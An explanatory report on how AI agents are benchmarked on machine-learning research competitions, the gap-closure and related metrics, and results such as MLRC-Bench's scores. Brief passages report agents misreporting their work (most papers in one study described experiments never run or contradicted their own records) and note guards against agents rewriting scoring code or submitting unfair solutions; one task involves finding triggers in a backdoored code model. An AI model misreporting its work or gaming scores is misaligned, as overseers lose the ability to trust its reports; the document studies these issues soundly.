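# How AI agents perform on open machine-learning research competitions that need new methods

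## What makes a machine-learning contest a test of research

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. Much of the field relies on contests, in which an organiser publishes a problem, a dataset and a scoring method, teams submit solutions, and a public leaderboard ranks them. Many contests test how well teams apply existing methods. Research competitions, mostly attached to academic conferences such as NeurIPS, pose problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly, such as how to remove the influence of particular examples from a model already trained on them. Since 2025, researchers have been giving these competitions to AI agents to find out whether the agents can develop new machine-learning methods or only apply existing ones.

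### Agents, scaffolds and trials

An agent, in this setting, is a language model that works in a loop. It edits code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next change. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, runs its commands, returns the output, stores a record of earlier attempts and sets the procedure for searching among solutions. In the simplest scaffolds, the model alternates between reasoning and acting along a single line of work. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes most recent scaffolds as searching over many candidate solutions, for example by keeping them in a tree or evolving a population of them.

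The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a platform that hosts data-science competitions. The model earned medals in 0.8% of the contests with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. This was partly because runs in MLAB and OpenHands tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until 24 hours had passed or it had produced 500 candidate solutions. In MLAB, the model also often opened files thousands of lines long, which used up the amount of text it could handle at once. Every score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even when people attribute it to the model alone.

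A trial is one complete run of an agent on one task. The details differ between test suites, but *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), a suite of seven conference competitions, is a good example. The agent receives a description of the problem and starter code that includes a baseline, a simple working solution that leaves room for improvement. The agent can edit only the part of the code that holds the method, though it can read the scoring scripts. It makes a change, runs the code, sees a score on development data and tries again, for at most 50 steps or five hours on most tasks. The test software saves a copy of the code after every change. At the end, it runs the copy with the best development score on a held-out test set, which is data the agent could not see while it worked.

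That last step guards against luck. After dozens of attempts on the same development data, a few will score well because they happen to suit those examples, and they will score worse on the held-out data. The researchers then compare the test score with the baseline's score and that of the top human solution, the best result people achieved on the same task. The agent's gap closure is the share of the distance between those two scores that it covers.

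A single attempt is a noisy measure of an agent's performance. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted.

### Three conditions

A contest tests research if no known recipe solves the problem, success can be measured objectively, and a human result exists for comparison. Zhang and colleagues used similar selection criteria. They wanted tasks that demand "genuine methodological innovation", and they ruled out problems that could be solved by searching exhaustively over settings, applying a standard algorithm to a new dataset, or prompting a language model cleverly. They also required public code, data and evaluation procedures, which excluded contests with qualitative judging.

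The absence of a recipe is the hardest of these to establish, since it means proving a negative. It is easier to measure how much a recipe can help. Jin and colleagues gathered the published write-ups and code of gold-medal teams from 148 Kaggle contests, had an agent distil them into written advice, and gave the advice to another agent facing 12 different contests. They took care that none of the 148 could have borrowed from the 12. The advice raised the agent's normalised score by 123.9% and helped on all 12 contests. On an energy-forecasting contest, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related contests behind the advice involved energy. If lessons from other contests can more than double a score, much of what those contests measure is command of existing practice. A research competition should require more than such advice can provide.

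A contest can meet this condition even if the winner had no new idea. A human team or an agent can top the leaderboard of an unsolved problem by carefully combining known tricks. A high score on a research competition is therefore weaker evidence of invention than it looks, and someone still has to read the solution to check whether the method is new.

An objective measurement lets a contest judge a method by whether it beats the baseline on unseen data, rather than by whether reviewers think the idea is good. But a good deal of research can't be tested this way, because no single number captures its success.

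The human result is needed to judge an agent's gain over a baseline, because two points could be nearly all that is achievable or a small fraction of it. The agent and human solutions must also be scored on the same data. When Zhang and colleagues could not use a contest's original test data, they made a new split of the development data and, if the top human solution was available, reproduced it and scored it on that split.

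### Tests that measure something else

Kaggle-style engineering contests come closest to testing research, but they mostly lack an open problem. The 75 contests in MLE-bench have objective scores and thousands of human entries, and an agent earns bronze, silver or gold by roughly the thresholds that applied to people (in a contest with more than a thousand teams, bronze means the top 10%). Chan and colleagues chose the contests to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at leading AI laboratories, and found that agents did well where well-known approaches were enough. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a rival set of tasks, argues that MLE-bench puts so much weight on data pipelines and submission formats that it may draw attention away from understanding machine learning itself.

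Human experts attempt some optimisation tasks under the same conditions as the agents. The best-known set is RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, which has seven tasks, six of them related to language modelling by Zhang and colleagues' count. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a similar exercise, in which people working with AI had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that others reached in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The measurement is clean, and the human comparison is better controlled than any leaderboard. But the human reference is what an expert achieves in a working day, which is a lower standard than the best entry in an open contest, and speeding up a script does not require a method that nobody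 has used before.

Writing a whole paper is closer to what scientists do, but much harder to grade. Several projects have used language models as reviewers, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider unreliable. For *Into the Unknown*, they instead asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and specify what a successful one must contain. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check on honesty, most often because the paper described work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The study differs from a competition in that no human-written versions of these follow-ups exist for comparison, and about half the proposed directions are exploratory, with no single quantity to improve.

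### Hard cases

A contest with "research" in its name may not test research. *1GC-7RC* (2026), short for "One Graphic Card, Seven Research Challenges", presents seven tasks in which an agent gets a dataset, picks a model design, writes the training code and tunes it. The paper accurately describes this as end-to-end machine-learning engineering, since an agent that carried out textbook practice flawlessly would do very well.

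Image classification on CIFAR-10 is a more instructive example of a task that fails as a test of research. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs, and for years it was a standard benchmark for new ideas. MLGym and other suites of research tasks for agents still include it, though Zhang and colleagues single it out as a problem that no longer represents current research. The task has an exact score and a long record of human results, but any recent language model will have seen a recipe for solving it many times in its training text. The same photographs could still be used to test research, for example in a contest on making a model unlearn some of its training examples.

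A contest can also be a poor test of research because its scores leave little room for improvement. In one MLE-bench contest, the task is to spot cacti in aerial photographs, and *MLE-World* (2026) reports that 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. An entry that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. Chan and colleagues' *MLE-Bench* code repository lists three other contests in which the top and median scores barely differ. Although these contests have all the formal elements of a test, including a top human solution, standard models already score about as high as possible. The gap between an ordinary solution and the best one is therefore about the size of the noise, and whether an agent closes it is almost no evidence of research ability.

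A contest on an open problem may meet every condition for a test of research when it runs, but if someone later publishes a solution, it may only test recall for models trained after that. Whether a contest tests research therefore depends on the date and on what the agent has read. Time also affects the comparison with humans. Chan and colleagues note that agents in MLE-bench often have more recent technology than the people whose medals they are matching.

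Zhang and colleagues left out contests that advances in large general-purpose models had effectively solved, and they plan to retire tasks as scores saturate. They also argue that contamination is less of a risk with academic competitions, because top teams must usually submit a report but may keep their code private. This only partly reduces the risk, since the report describes the idea. Chan and colleagues compared agents' code with the top public solutions to each contest and disqualified anything more than 60% similar. This check catches copied code but would miss a copied idea implemented in new code.

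The most convincing answer so far comes from Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks that each require an improvement to one component of a machine-learning system. They gave every task several strong baselines, including the best published method they could reproduce, and showed the agent the code for all of them, so an agent that only recalls the literature can match the baselines but not beat them. They also turned off web search in the main experiments. Their approach can't rule out that a better method appeared somewhere they did not look, but it compares agents with more current methods than a human leaderboard frozen in 2022 or 2023 does.

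### Why the distinction matters

AI companies want agents that can do AI research, but they also treat that ability as a risk, because a system that can improve machine-learning systems could help build its own successors. Chan and colleagues proposed their benchmark partly as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions.

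Agents have improved quickly on engineering contests. They won medals in 16.9% of MLE-bench contests in late 2024, and *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei, reported 70.2%. *Praxist* (2026) reports 73.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in its ordinary coding tool and 80.0% for a DeepSeek model in a more elaborate research scaffold, each from a single run through all 75 contests. If these contests measured research ability, the scores would suggest that the problem of building agents that can do research is mostly solved.

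There are reasons to doubt that inference. Lyu and colleagues found that tuning was considerably easier for agents than inventing a method that held up across settings. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on skills relevant to speeding up AI research, and some of the tasks called for judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary explains this result by the limits of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers,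 but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

Research competitions sit between those two kinds of work. A computer can check the result, as in coding, but nobody can tell the agent which approach will produce it.

Optimisation is valuable even when it produces no new ideas. A laboratory benefits from training its models faster however it does so, and many small gains might matter more than an occasional invention. Optimising a score and finding a method may not be separate skills, either. The ScienceFlow team cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly revises code using feedback from an automatic evaluator, to show that such a loop can improve algorithms themselves. But an agent may be good at raising a fixed score without being able to find a new method, and such an agent will stall on problems where the known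 methods no longer bring gains.

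## How the gap to human solutions is measured

Averaging raw scores from different contests makes little sense, because one contest may count correct labels while another measures how well a predicted rainfall map matches the radar. Gap closure puts results on a common scale by comparing each one with two other scores on the same task:

gap closure = (agent score − baseline score) / (top human score − baseline score) × 100

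Zhang and colleagues use "relative improvement to human solution" as their main score, on which the baseline gets 0 and the top human solution gets 100.

Suppose a baseline labels 60% of test images correctly and the winning team reaches 80%, a gap of 20 points. An agent that reaches 65% has covered 5 of those points, so its gap closure is 5/20 × 100 = 25. An agent that reaches only 57% gets −3/20 × 100 = −15, and one that reaches 84% beats the winner and gets 24/20 × 100 = 120. An agent could always get 0 by submitting the baseline unchanged, so a negative result means its changes lowered accuracy on the test data, even if they seemed to help on the development data.

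The formula also works when lower scores are better. In terms of error rates, the first agent's result is (35 − 40) / (20 − 40) × 100, which is again 25. Changing the units doesn't affect the result either.

Noise affects the result more when the gap is small. If repeated runs of the same code vary by one point, gap closure varies by 5 percentage points when the human lead is 20 points, and by 50 when the lead is 2. If there is no lead, the formula divides by zero. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the gap between a language model working alone and a specialist model, and defines the score only for tasks where the specialist is ahead.

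### What changes the figure when the agent's work stays the same

A weak baseline makes every agent look better. If an agent scores 65% and the winner 80%, the agent's gap closure is 62.5 with a baseline of 40%, 25 with a baseline of 60%, and about 6 with a baseline of 64%. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts agents on the CIFAR-10 image task with code that classifies 49.7% of the images correctly, which leaves a lot to gain from textbook methods. *AIRS-Bench* (2026), a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers, provides no baseline code. It sets zero at the worst score of any agent tested, so adding one very bad agent can raise the scores of the others.

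The agent's score depends on which human result the testers compare it with. If they replace the winner's 80% with the 90% reached by a paper published after the contest, the agent's score falls from 25 to 17. If they use a middling entrant at 66%, it rises to 83. Zhang and colleagues use the top participants at the time of the contest, while AIRS-Bench uses the best result published by the time the benchmark came out. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test built from game-like puzzles, ten members of the public try each puzzle. The reference is the upper-median player among those who finish a level, such as the third of five, so that one exceptional player can't set the standard.

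The same number can therefore mean different things. Reinforcement learning researchers use a similar measure, the human-normalised score, which sets random play at zero. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) points out that a score of 1.0 means human-level performance if the reference is an average person, and a score above 1.0 means superhuman performance if the reference is the best person.

Gap closure counts every point equally, but the last few points are often the hardest to gain. If the baseline is 90% accurate, the agent 96% and the top human solution 99%, the agent closes 67% of the gap but still makes four times as many errors as the human solution. AIRS-Bench corrects for this by converting each score *s* to −log₁₀|*s* − *s*_opt|, where *s*_opt is the best possible score, and then normalising the result (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026). In the example, the distances from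 a perfect score are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, which convert to 1, 1.40 and 2. With the baseline set to zero, the agent closes only 40% of the gap on this scale.

The drawback is that a perfect score becomes infinite. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports an infinite average on one language task because a run got a perfect score. The paper adds that such results usually come from unfair solutions.

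Lyu and colleagues use a different scale. They place the worst of several established methods at 0, the best at 50 and the highest value the metric allows at 100, with a smooth curve through the three points. If those methods range from 80% to 95% accuracy, an agent at 97.5% has a gap closure of 117 but scores 72 on their scale. A score of 50 means the agent matches the best established method, not that it reaches half of human performance.

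Gap closure has no lower limit, so one very negative score can outweigh several good ones in an average. An agent that scores 40, 30 and −400 on three tasks averages −110. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a single score of −94.7 put Claude 3.5 Sonnet last of five models by average gap closure. It ranked first in the same runs by average percentage improvement over the baseline, largely because one task had a very weak baseline.

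One remedy is to count successes instead of averaging scores, so that a very bad score counts the same as a near miss. *NatureBench* (2026), a set of 90 tasks from papers in Nature journals, ranks agents by the share of tasks on which they beat the published result by a clear margin.

Another remedy is to limit the range of scores. *FML-bench* counts anything below the baseline as 0. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, limits scores to between 0 and 100. This keeps extreme scores from distorting the average, but the lower limit favours erratic agents. An agent whose changes gain ten points half the time and lose ten points the other half averages 0 without that limit and 5 with it. An upper limit also hides any improvement beyond the reference solution.

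Lyu and colleagues instead make failures count for more. They test each method in several settings and take the geometric mean of its scores, so a method that scores 0 in one setting gets 0 for the whole task.

An agent's score depends on whether its repeated trials are averaged or only the best one is counted. Four trials that score 0, 5, 10 and 45 have a mean (avg@4) of 15 and a best-of-4 of 45. Cole and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task, and for the seven strongest models the best-of-eight score was 13.7 to 18.3 points above the mean. The choice can also affect the ranking. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 44.2 to 41.6 on the mean, but the two are nearly tied on best-of-eight, at 58.3 and 58.4.

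Best-of-k shows what repeated attempts can reach, but it picks the best attempt using final test scores, which someone using the agent on a new problem would not have. When Cole and colleagues picked it using the agents' own development scores instead, about half of the gain remained. Zhang and colleagues also report the best of eight trials.

The measured gap also depends on which result from a trial is counted. Nathani and colleagues report both the best result an agent obtained at any point and the best one it submitted. On an image-captioning task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored 0.298, above the baseline's 0.279, but its best submission scored 0.125.

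**Time and compute.** Entrants in open contests often have weeks or months, and many use their own hardware, while an agent may have a few hours on one GPU. On METR's RE-Bench, according to Nathani and colleagues' summary, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents, so a comparison at only one of these limits would have been misleading.

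The time limit can also change how the models rank. Cole and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 at short limits, while Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the full limit. Costs also differed under the same time limit. At list prices, an attempt at the full limit cost about $235 with Astra and about $105 with Fable 5.2.

### Scales with other reference points

RE-Bench calculates scores the same way as gap closure, with the starting solution at 0 and a reference solution at 1. A score of 1 means only that the agent performed as well as that particular reference solution.

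Cole and colleagues compare their scale to RE-Bench's, but they set its upper reference points in different ways for different tasks. Six tasks use an exact answer, such as solving every chess puzzle, and another six use an estimated engineering limit. Others use the best known result plus a margin, a model or reference solution that indicates what is attainable, or a target the task's designers chose. Some of these points may be impossible to reach and others possible to beat, so Cole and colleagues warn against reading the scores as percentages of human capability.

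The "performance gap recovered" metric comes from research on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model (the student) learns from the sometimes mistaken labels of a weaker one (the teacher). The metric is 0 if the student only matches the teacher's performance and 1 if it performs as well as it does with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels and 80% with correct ones, the method has recovered half of the gap.

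Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this score in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to compare agents with people. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. A score of 0.97 means that, for this pair of models and this dataset, the agents' method helped nearly as much as correct labels would have. It does not mean 97% of human performance, because the scale has no human reference point.

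The score also leaves out how much work went into the result, which took the agents a combined 800 hours. It doesn't show whether a method will work elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

The reference points of these scales compare as follows.

| Test | Score of zero | Full score |
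|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Baseline in the starter code | Top human solution in the contest |
| RE-Bench | Starting solution | Reference solution |
| Cole and colleagues | Starting solution | Estimate of what is attainable |
| *AIRS-Bench* | Worst agent tested | Best published result |
| Lyu and colleagues | Worst of the established methods | Best value the metric allows |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | Language model alone | Specialist model |
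| Wen and colleagues | Weak teacher | Student trained on correct labels |

FML-bench divides the agent's gain by the whole theoretical range of the metric, so a gain of five percentage points in accuracy always counts as 0.05. The score is easy to calculate for a new task because it requires no human result, but it doesn't show whether those five points are nearly all of the best human solution's gain or only a small part of it.

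### Medals and ranks

Medals and percentile ranks compare an agent with all the entrants instead of only the winner. MLE-bench awards medals by Kaggle's rules, under which the standard depends on the number of teams. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% if there are fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 100 if there are between 250 and 999. The top 100 is 40% of the field in a contest with 250 teams but about 10% in one with 999.

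Medals also don't show how far an agent's score is from the human solutions. An agent that just misses bronze counts the same as one that never produced a valid entry. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, beat the median entrant in 29.4% of the contests but won medals in only 16.9%. A percentile rank keeps more of this information, but it depends on who entered, so the same solution will rank higher in a contest full of beginners.

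The ranks are also approximate. Kaggle often keeps a contest's test data private, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. In those cases, they rank an agent's score on the new test set against leaderboard scores from the original one. They checked that a sample submission scored similarly on both, and expect the comparison to be fair on average.

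FML-bench also ranks agents against one another. Its pairwise win rate is the share of other agents that an agent beats, averaged over the tasks. Rescaling a metric doesn't change the win rate as long as the results stay in the same order. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and an agent that beats all the others could still be far behind the best human solution.

### Performance profiles and the area under them

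Nathani and colleagues used performance profiles instead of averaging raw scores or ranks. Averaging raw scores would give some tasks too much weight because of their units, and averaging ranks can penalise agents that solve a task equally well. Dolan and Moré introduced performance profiles in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* to compare programs that solve mathematical problems.

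The first step is to compare each agent with the best one on the same task. The performance ratio is the best agent's score divided by the agent's own score, or the inverse if lower scores are better. The best agent therefore has a ratio of 1, and if higher scores are better, an agent with half the best score has a ratio of 2.

An agent's performance profile, ρ(τ), is the share of tasks on which its ratio is no greater than τ. At τ = 1 it gives the share of tasks on which the agent is the best or ties for best, and it rises towards 1 as τ grows. The area under the profile, or AUP, turns this curve into a single number:

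AUP = ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ = τ_max

Here τ_max is the smallest value at which every agent's profile has reached 1. A larger area is better.

Suppose two agents attempt three tasks on which higher scores are better.

| Task | Score of A | Score of B | Ratio of A | Ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 | 1 | 1.25 |

The largest ratio, 1.5, is τ_max. A's profile stays at two thirds between 1 and 1.5, so its AUP is 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333. B's profile is one third from 1 to 1.25, two thirds from there to 1.33, and 1 from there to 1.5. These pieces have areas of 0.083, 0.056 and 0.167. B's AUP is their sum, 0.306, so A wins narrowly. With plain ratios, the AUP can also be calculated as τ_max minus the agent's average ratio.

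The example uses plain ratios because the definition in *MLGym* is inconsistent. It compares the logarithm of each ratio with τ, so the best agent's value is 0, but it starts the integral at 1. Plots of performance profiles can use a plain or a logarithmic scale, and *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) shows the same profile both ways.

Adding a third agent, C, which scores 40, 100 and 40, raises A's ratio on task 2 to 2.5 and B's to 1.67, and τ_max becomes 2.5. The AUPs are then 1.00 for A, 1.08 for B and 0.88 for C. B now ranks above A, although neither agent's scores have changed. *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms* (2017) warns that profiles depend strongly on which competitors are included. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) warns that removing the best competitor can change the order of the rest.

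Adding C also raised both of the other agents' AUPs, so expressing one agent's AUP as a percentage of another's means little. Nathani and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 99% of o1-preview's AUP (1.140 against 1.150). Adding an agent to the comparison that did much worse on every task would push that percentage closer to 100.

AUP doesn't use human scores, so in the first example A and B would get the same AUPs whether the best human solution scored 85 or 99 on every task. The ratios, unlike gap closure, also depend on how the testers express the metric. Accuracies of 99% and 98% give a ratio of 1.01, but the same results expressed as error rates, 1% and 2%, give a ratio of 2.

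Dolan and Moré show that a profile is insensitive to results on a few problems if there are enough problems in total. The area under the profile (AUP) is more sensitive, since one very large ratio can raise an agent's average ratio and leave its AUP far below the others'. Nathani and colleagues limit this effect by giving any agent that fails, or does worse than the baseline, a ratio 5% above the baseline's, so a complete failure lowers the AUP no more than falling just short of the baseline does.

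### Comparing figures from different tests

Comparing two gap-closure figures requires knowing what baseline and upper reference point each one uses, and when the testers set them. It also requires knowing whether the testers cut off negative scores, whether they report the mean or the best of several trials, and how much time and computing power the agents and people had. The choice of tasks can also affect the comparison.

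Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 9.3 for their best agent in 2025, and Cole and colleagues reported 54.6 for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. Both scores are average shares of the distance from a baseline to an upper reference point, but they don't show that agents have become six times as good, because the two tests measured that distance differently. Zhang and colleagues used the best of eight trials per task, while Cole and colleagues used the mean of eight, which is a stricter standard. Cole and colleagues were more lenient with negative scores, which they counted as 0, while Zhang and colleagues let them lower the average. The upper reference point was the top human solution in the first test and often an estimate in the second. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks on which a leading agent got two thirds of the way to that point in preliminary trials, which kept the scores down.

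The two figures therefore can't show how much agents improved. Measuring that would require running the newer model on the older tasks under the same rules. If a test's raw scores are published, readers can at least recalculate the results with a different baseline or human score, and check whether one task accounts for most of the average.

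## MLRC-Bench: seven conference competitions and what agents scored

Zhang and colleagues built MLRC-Bench in 2025 from seven conference competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They tested five language models, the newest from January 2025, and the best closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human solution. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores now show only where agents started. Most of the 9.3% comes from a single task, and leaving out a different task changes the ranking of the models.

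### The seven tasks

Zhang and colleagues looked through competitions at conferences and workshops on machine learning, language processing, data mining and computer vision. They excluded problems that a standard method could solve, as well as contests that were too old, put little emphasis on new algorithms, or had data or code that nobody could reproduce.

| Task | What a solution must do | Contest | Run time allowed | GPU memory | Top human gain over baseline |
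|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model merging | Combine specialised language models into one generalist | NeurIPS 2024 | 1 hour | 48 GB | 68% |
| Backdoor triggers | Find hidden phrases that make a model write malicious code | NeurIPS 2024 | 30 minutes | 48 GB | 621% |
| Action localisation | Name each action in a video and mark its start and end | ECCV 2024 workshop | 30 minutes | 16 GB | 285% |
| Rainfall | Predict rain from satellite images | NeurIPS 2023 | 30 minutes | 48 GB | 212% |
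| Unlearning | Make an image classifier forget chosen training examples | NeurIPS 2023 | 30 minutes | 16 GB | 62% |
| Product recommendation | Predict the next product a shopper will look at | KDD Cup 2023 | 30 minutes | 16 GB | 413% |
| Meta-learning | Learn to sort images in a new field from a few examples | NeurIPS 2022 | 3.5 hours | 16 GB | 305% |

In the merging task, the agent receives language models already trained for particular skills. It has to combine their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, into one model that does well on hidden tasks. The baseline averages the parameters.

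The backdoor task uses a code-writing model that someone has tampered with so that certain phrases make it produce malicious code. The agent gets the malicious code and has to work out the phrases, each at most ten tokens (words or parts of words) long. The score depends on how closely the agent's phrases resemble the real ones and how reliably they trigger the malicious code.

In the rainfall competition, a solution gets one hour of satellite images and has to predict a rain map for every 15 minutes of the next eight hours. Each satellite pixel covers about 12 km by 12 km and each map pixel about 2 km by 2 km, so the solution has to add spatial detail as well as forecast.

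Unlearning is relevant to privacy rules that let people ask for their data to be removed. Retraining a model from scratch without that data would remove its influence thoroughly. Contestants must find a quicker method that changes the existing model so that it behaves like the retrained one and stays accurate on everything else.

In the meta-learning task, a solution has to learn to recognise categories from one to 20 labelled images per category. The images come from fields as different as healthcare and manufacturing.

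In all seven competitions, the winning human entries scored between 1.6 and 7.2 times as high as the baselines, so the agents had plenty of room to improve on them.

### From starter code to test score

The organisers of the original contests all arranged their code differently, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote it to a common layout that lets one command run any method on any task. Some tasks provide no training data. Every task comes with a summary of ideas from human solutions, which the researchers can show the agent or hold back.

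The agent can change files only in a folder called "methods". This keeps its effort on the method and prevents the simplest way to cheat, rewriting the scoring code.

Each trial is usually limited to 50 steps or five hours, but rainfall trials get twice as much because the baseline takes longer to train. The limits in the table apply to the solution itself. Zhang and colleagues set them to suit their hardware, and argue that they stop an agent from winning by brute computing power. A meta-learning solution that used its full 3.5 hours could run only once in a five-hour trial.

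When the trial ends, the software sends the snapshot (saved copy of the code) with the highest development score to the hidden test. Zhang and colleagues also measure each solution's runtime and lines of code, but these don't affect which snapshot is chosen.

On several tasks, the test data differ in kind from the development data. Agents develop their unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, but the test uses a classifier that estimates people's age group from face photos. In the backdoor task, agents develop on a model with five known trigger phrases and are tested on models with tens of secret ones. The rainfall test covers the same region a year later, and the meta-learning test uses five datasets not used in training.

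This is a sensible way to test research, since a new method should work on more than the data its inventor had. But it makes the development score a weaker guide to which snapshot is best, and a method can look good throughout a trial and then fail.

### What the five models scored

All five models used the MLAB scaffold. Each had eight trials per task, and the table gives the gap closure of the best trial.

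| Task | Gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model merging | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Backdoor triggers | 12.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| Action localisation | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Rainfall | 43.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.2 | −18.0 | 3.6 | −94.7 |
| Product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
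| Meta-learning | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Average | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −5.2 |

No model got halfway to the top human solution on any task. In ten of the 35 cases, even the best of eight trials did worse on the test than the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues count a result as a success if it closes at least 5% of the gap, a low standard that 12 of the 35 results meet. Two scores on merging round to 5.0 but fall just short. Ten of the 12 successes are on rainfall, where the researchers suspect that similar solutions were easy to find online, and on backdoor triggers, where the baseline was little better than guessing.

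Some of the failures were small changes to the baseline that didn't help. On the merging task, o3-mini replaced the average of the models' parameters with their median and scored slightly below the baseline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a median is less stable than an average when there are few models to combine. But their version of the task has only two models, and the median of two numbers is normally their average. The scores probably differed because the median function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, returns the lower of two middle values. If so, the agent's method took the smaller of each pair of parameters.

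### How much the averages depend on single tasks

Gemini's scores on the seven tasks total 65.1 points, of which 43.1 came from the rainfall task. Without that task, its average falls from 9.3 to 3.7. The other models' averages also fall, and GPT-4o's becomes negative.

| Model | All seven tasks | Without rainfall | Without unlearning | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
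| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | −1.6 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| o3-mini | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.2 | −8.5 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last only because of its result on the unlearning task. Its solution first trained the classifier to get the unwanted examples wrong, then retrained it on the examples it was supposed to keep. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pursuing these two goals one after the other, instead of balancing them at every step, damaged the classifier. At least one of Claude's eight trials beat the baseline on the development data, but none did on the test data.

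The scale magnified this failure. Claude's solution scored 59% below the baseline and lost 94.7 points, because the top human solution had beaten the baseline by only 62%, the smallest proportional lead on any task. On backdoor triggers, Claude beat the baseline by 248% but earned only 39.9 points, because the top human solution had beaten the baseline by 621%.

If the unlearning competition is excluded, Claude comes within 0.2 points of Gemini, and GPT-4o is close behind. Such small differences mean very little because each score is the best of eight noisy trials. The scores are also close if negative scores are counted as 0, with Gemini at 9.5, Claude at 9.0 and GPT-4o at 8.7.

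Without rainfall and unlearning, Claude is well ahead, but its lead also depends on one task, backdoor triggers, which accounts for 39.9 of its remaining 43.8 points. Across the other four tasks (merging, action localisation, product recommendation and meta-learning), no model averages more than 1 point.

No one of these averages is the true one, because dropping tasks after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking of the models. The ranking is therefore not good evidence of which model was the better researcher. The evidence that the scores were low is much stronger. No model reaches 10 in any column of the table, and the agents' progress was concentrated in two or three of the seven problems.

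### Giving the agent ideas

An agent might score badly because it has poor ideas or because it can't turn good ones into working code. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o in two further conditions. In one, it received ideas from Chain-of-Ideas, a separate agent that arranges related papers into sequences to show how a line of research has developed. Chain-of-Ideas used OpenAI's o1 model here. In the other, GPT-4o received human ideas taken from leading papers and top contestants' reports, so what remained was mostly to write the code.

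Neither AI-generated nor human ideas helped consistently. The average over all seven tasks rose from 5.4 to 7.1 with the AI-generated ideas and fell to 3.5 with the human ones. These averages are as unreliable as the earlier ones, and each recalculation gives a different condition the highest average.

| GPT-4o working with | All seven tasks | Without rainfall | Without rainfall or unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
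| No supplied ideas | 5.4 | −1.6 | 1.7 |
| AI-generated ideas | 7.1 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Human ideas | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

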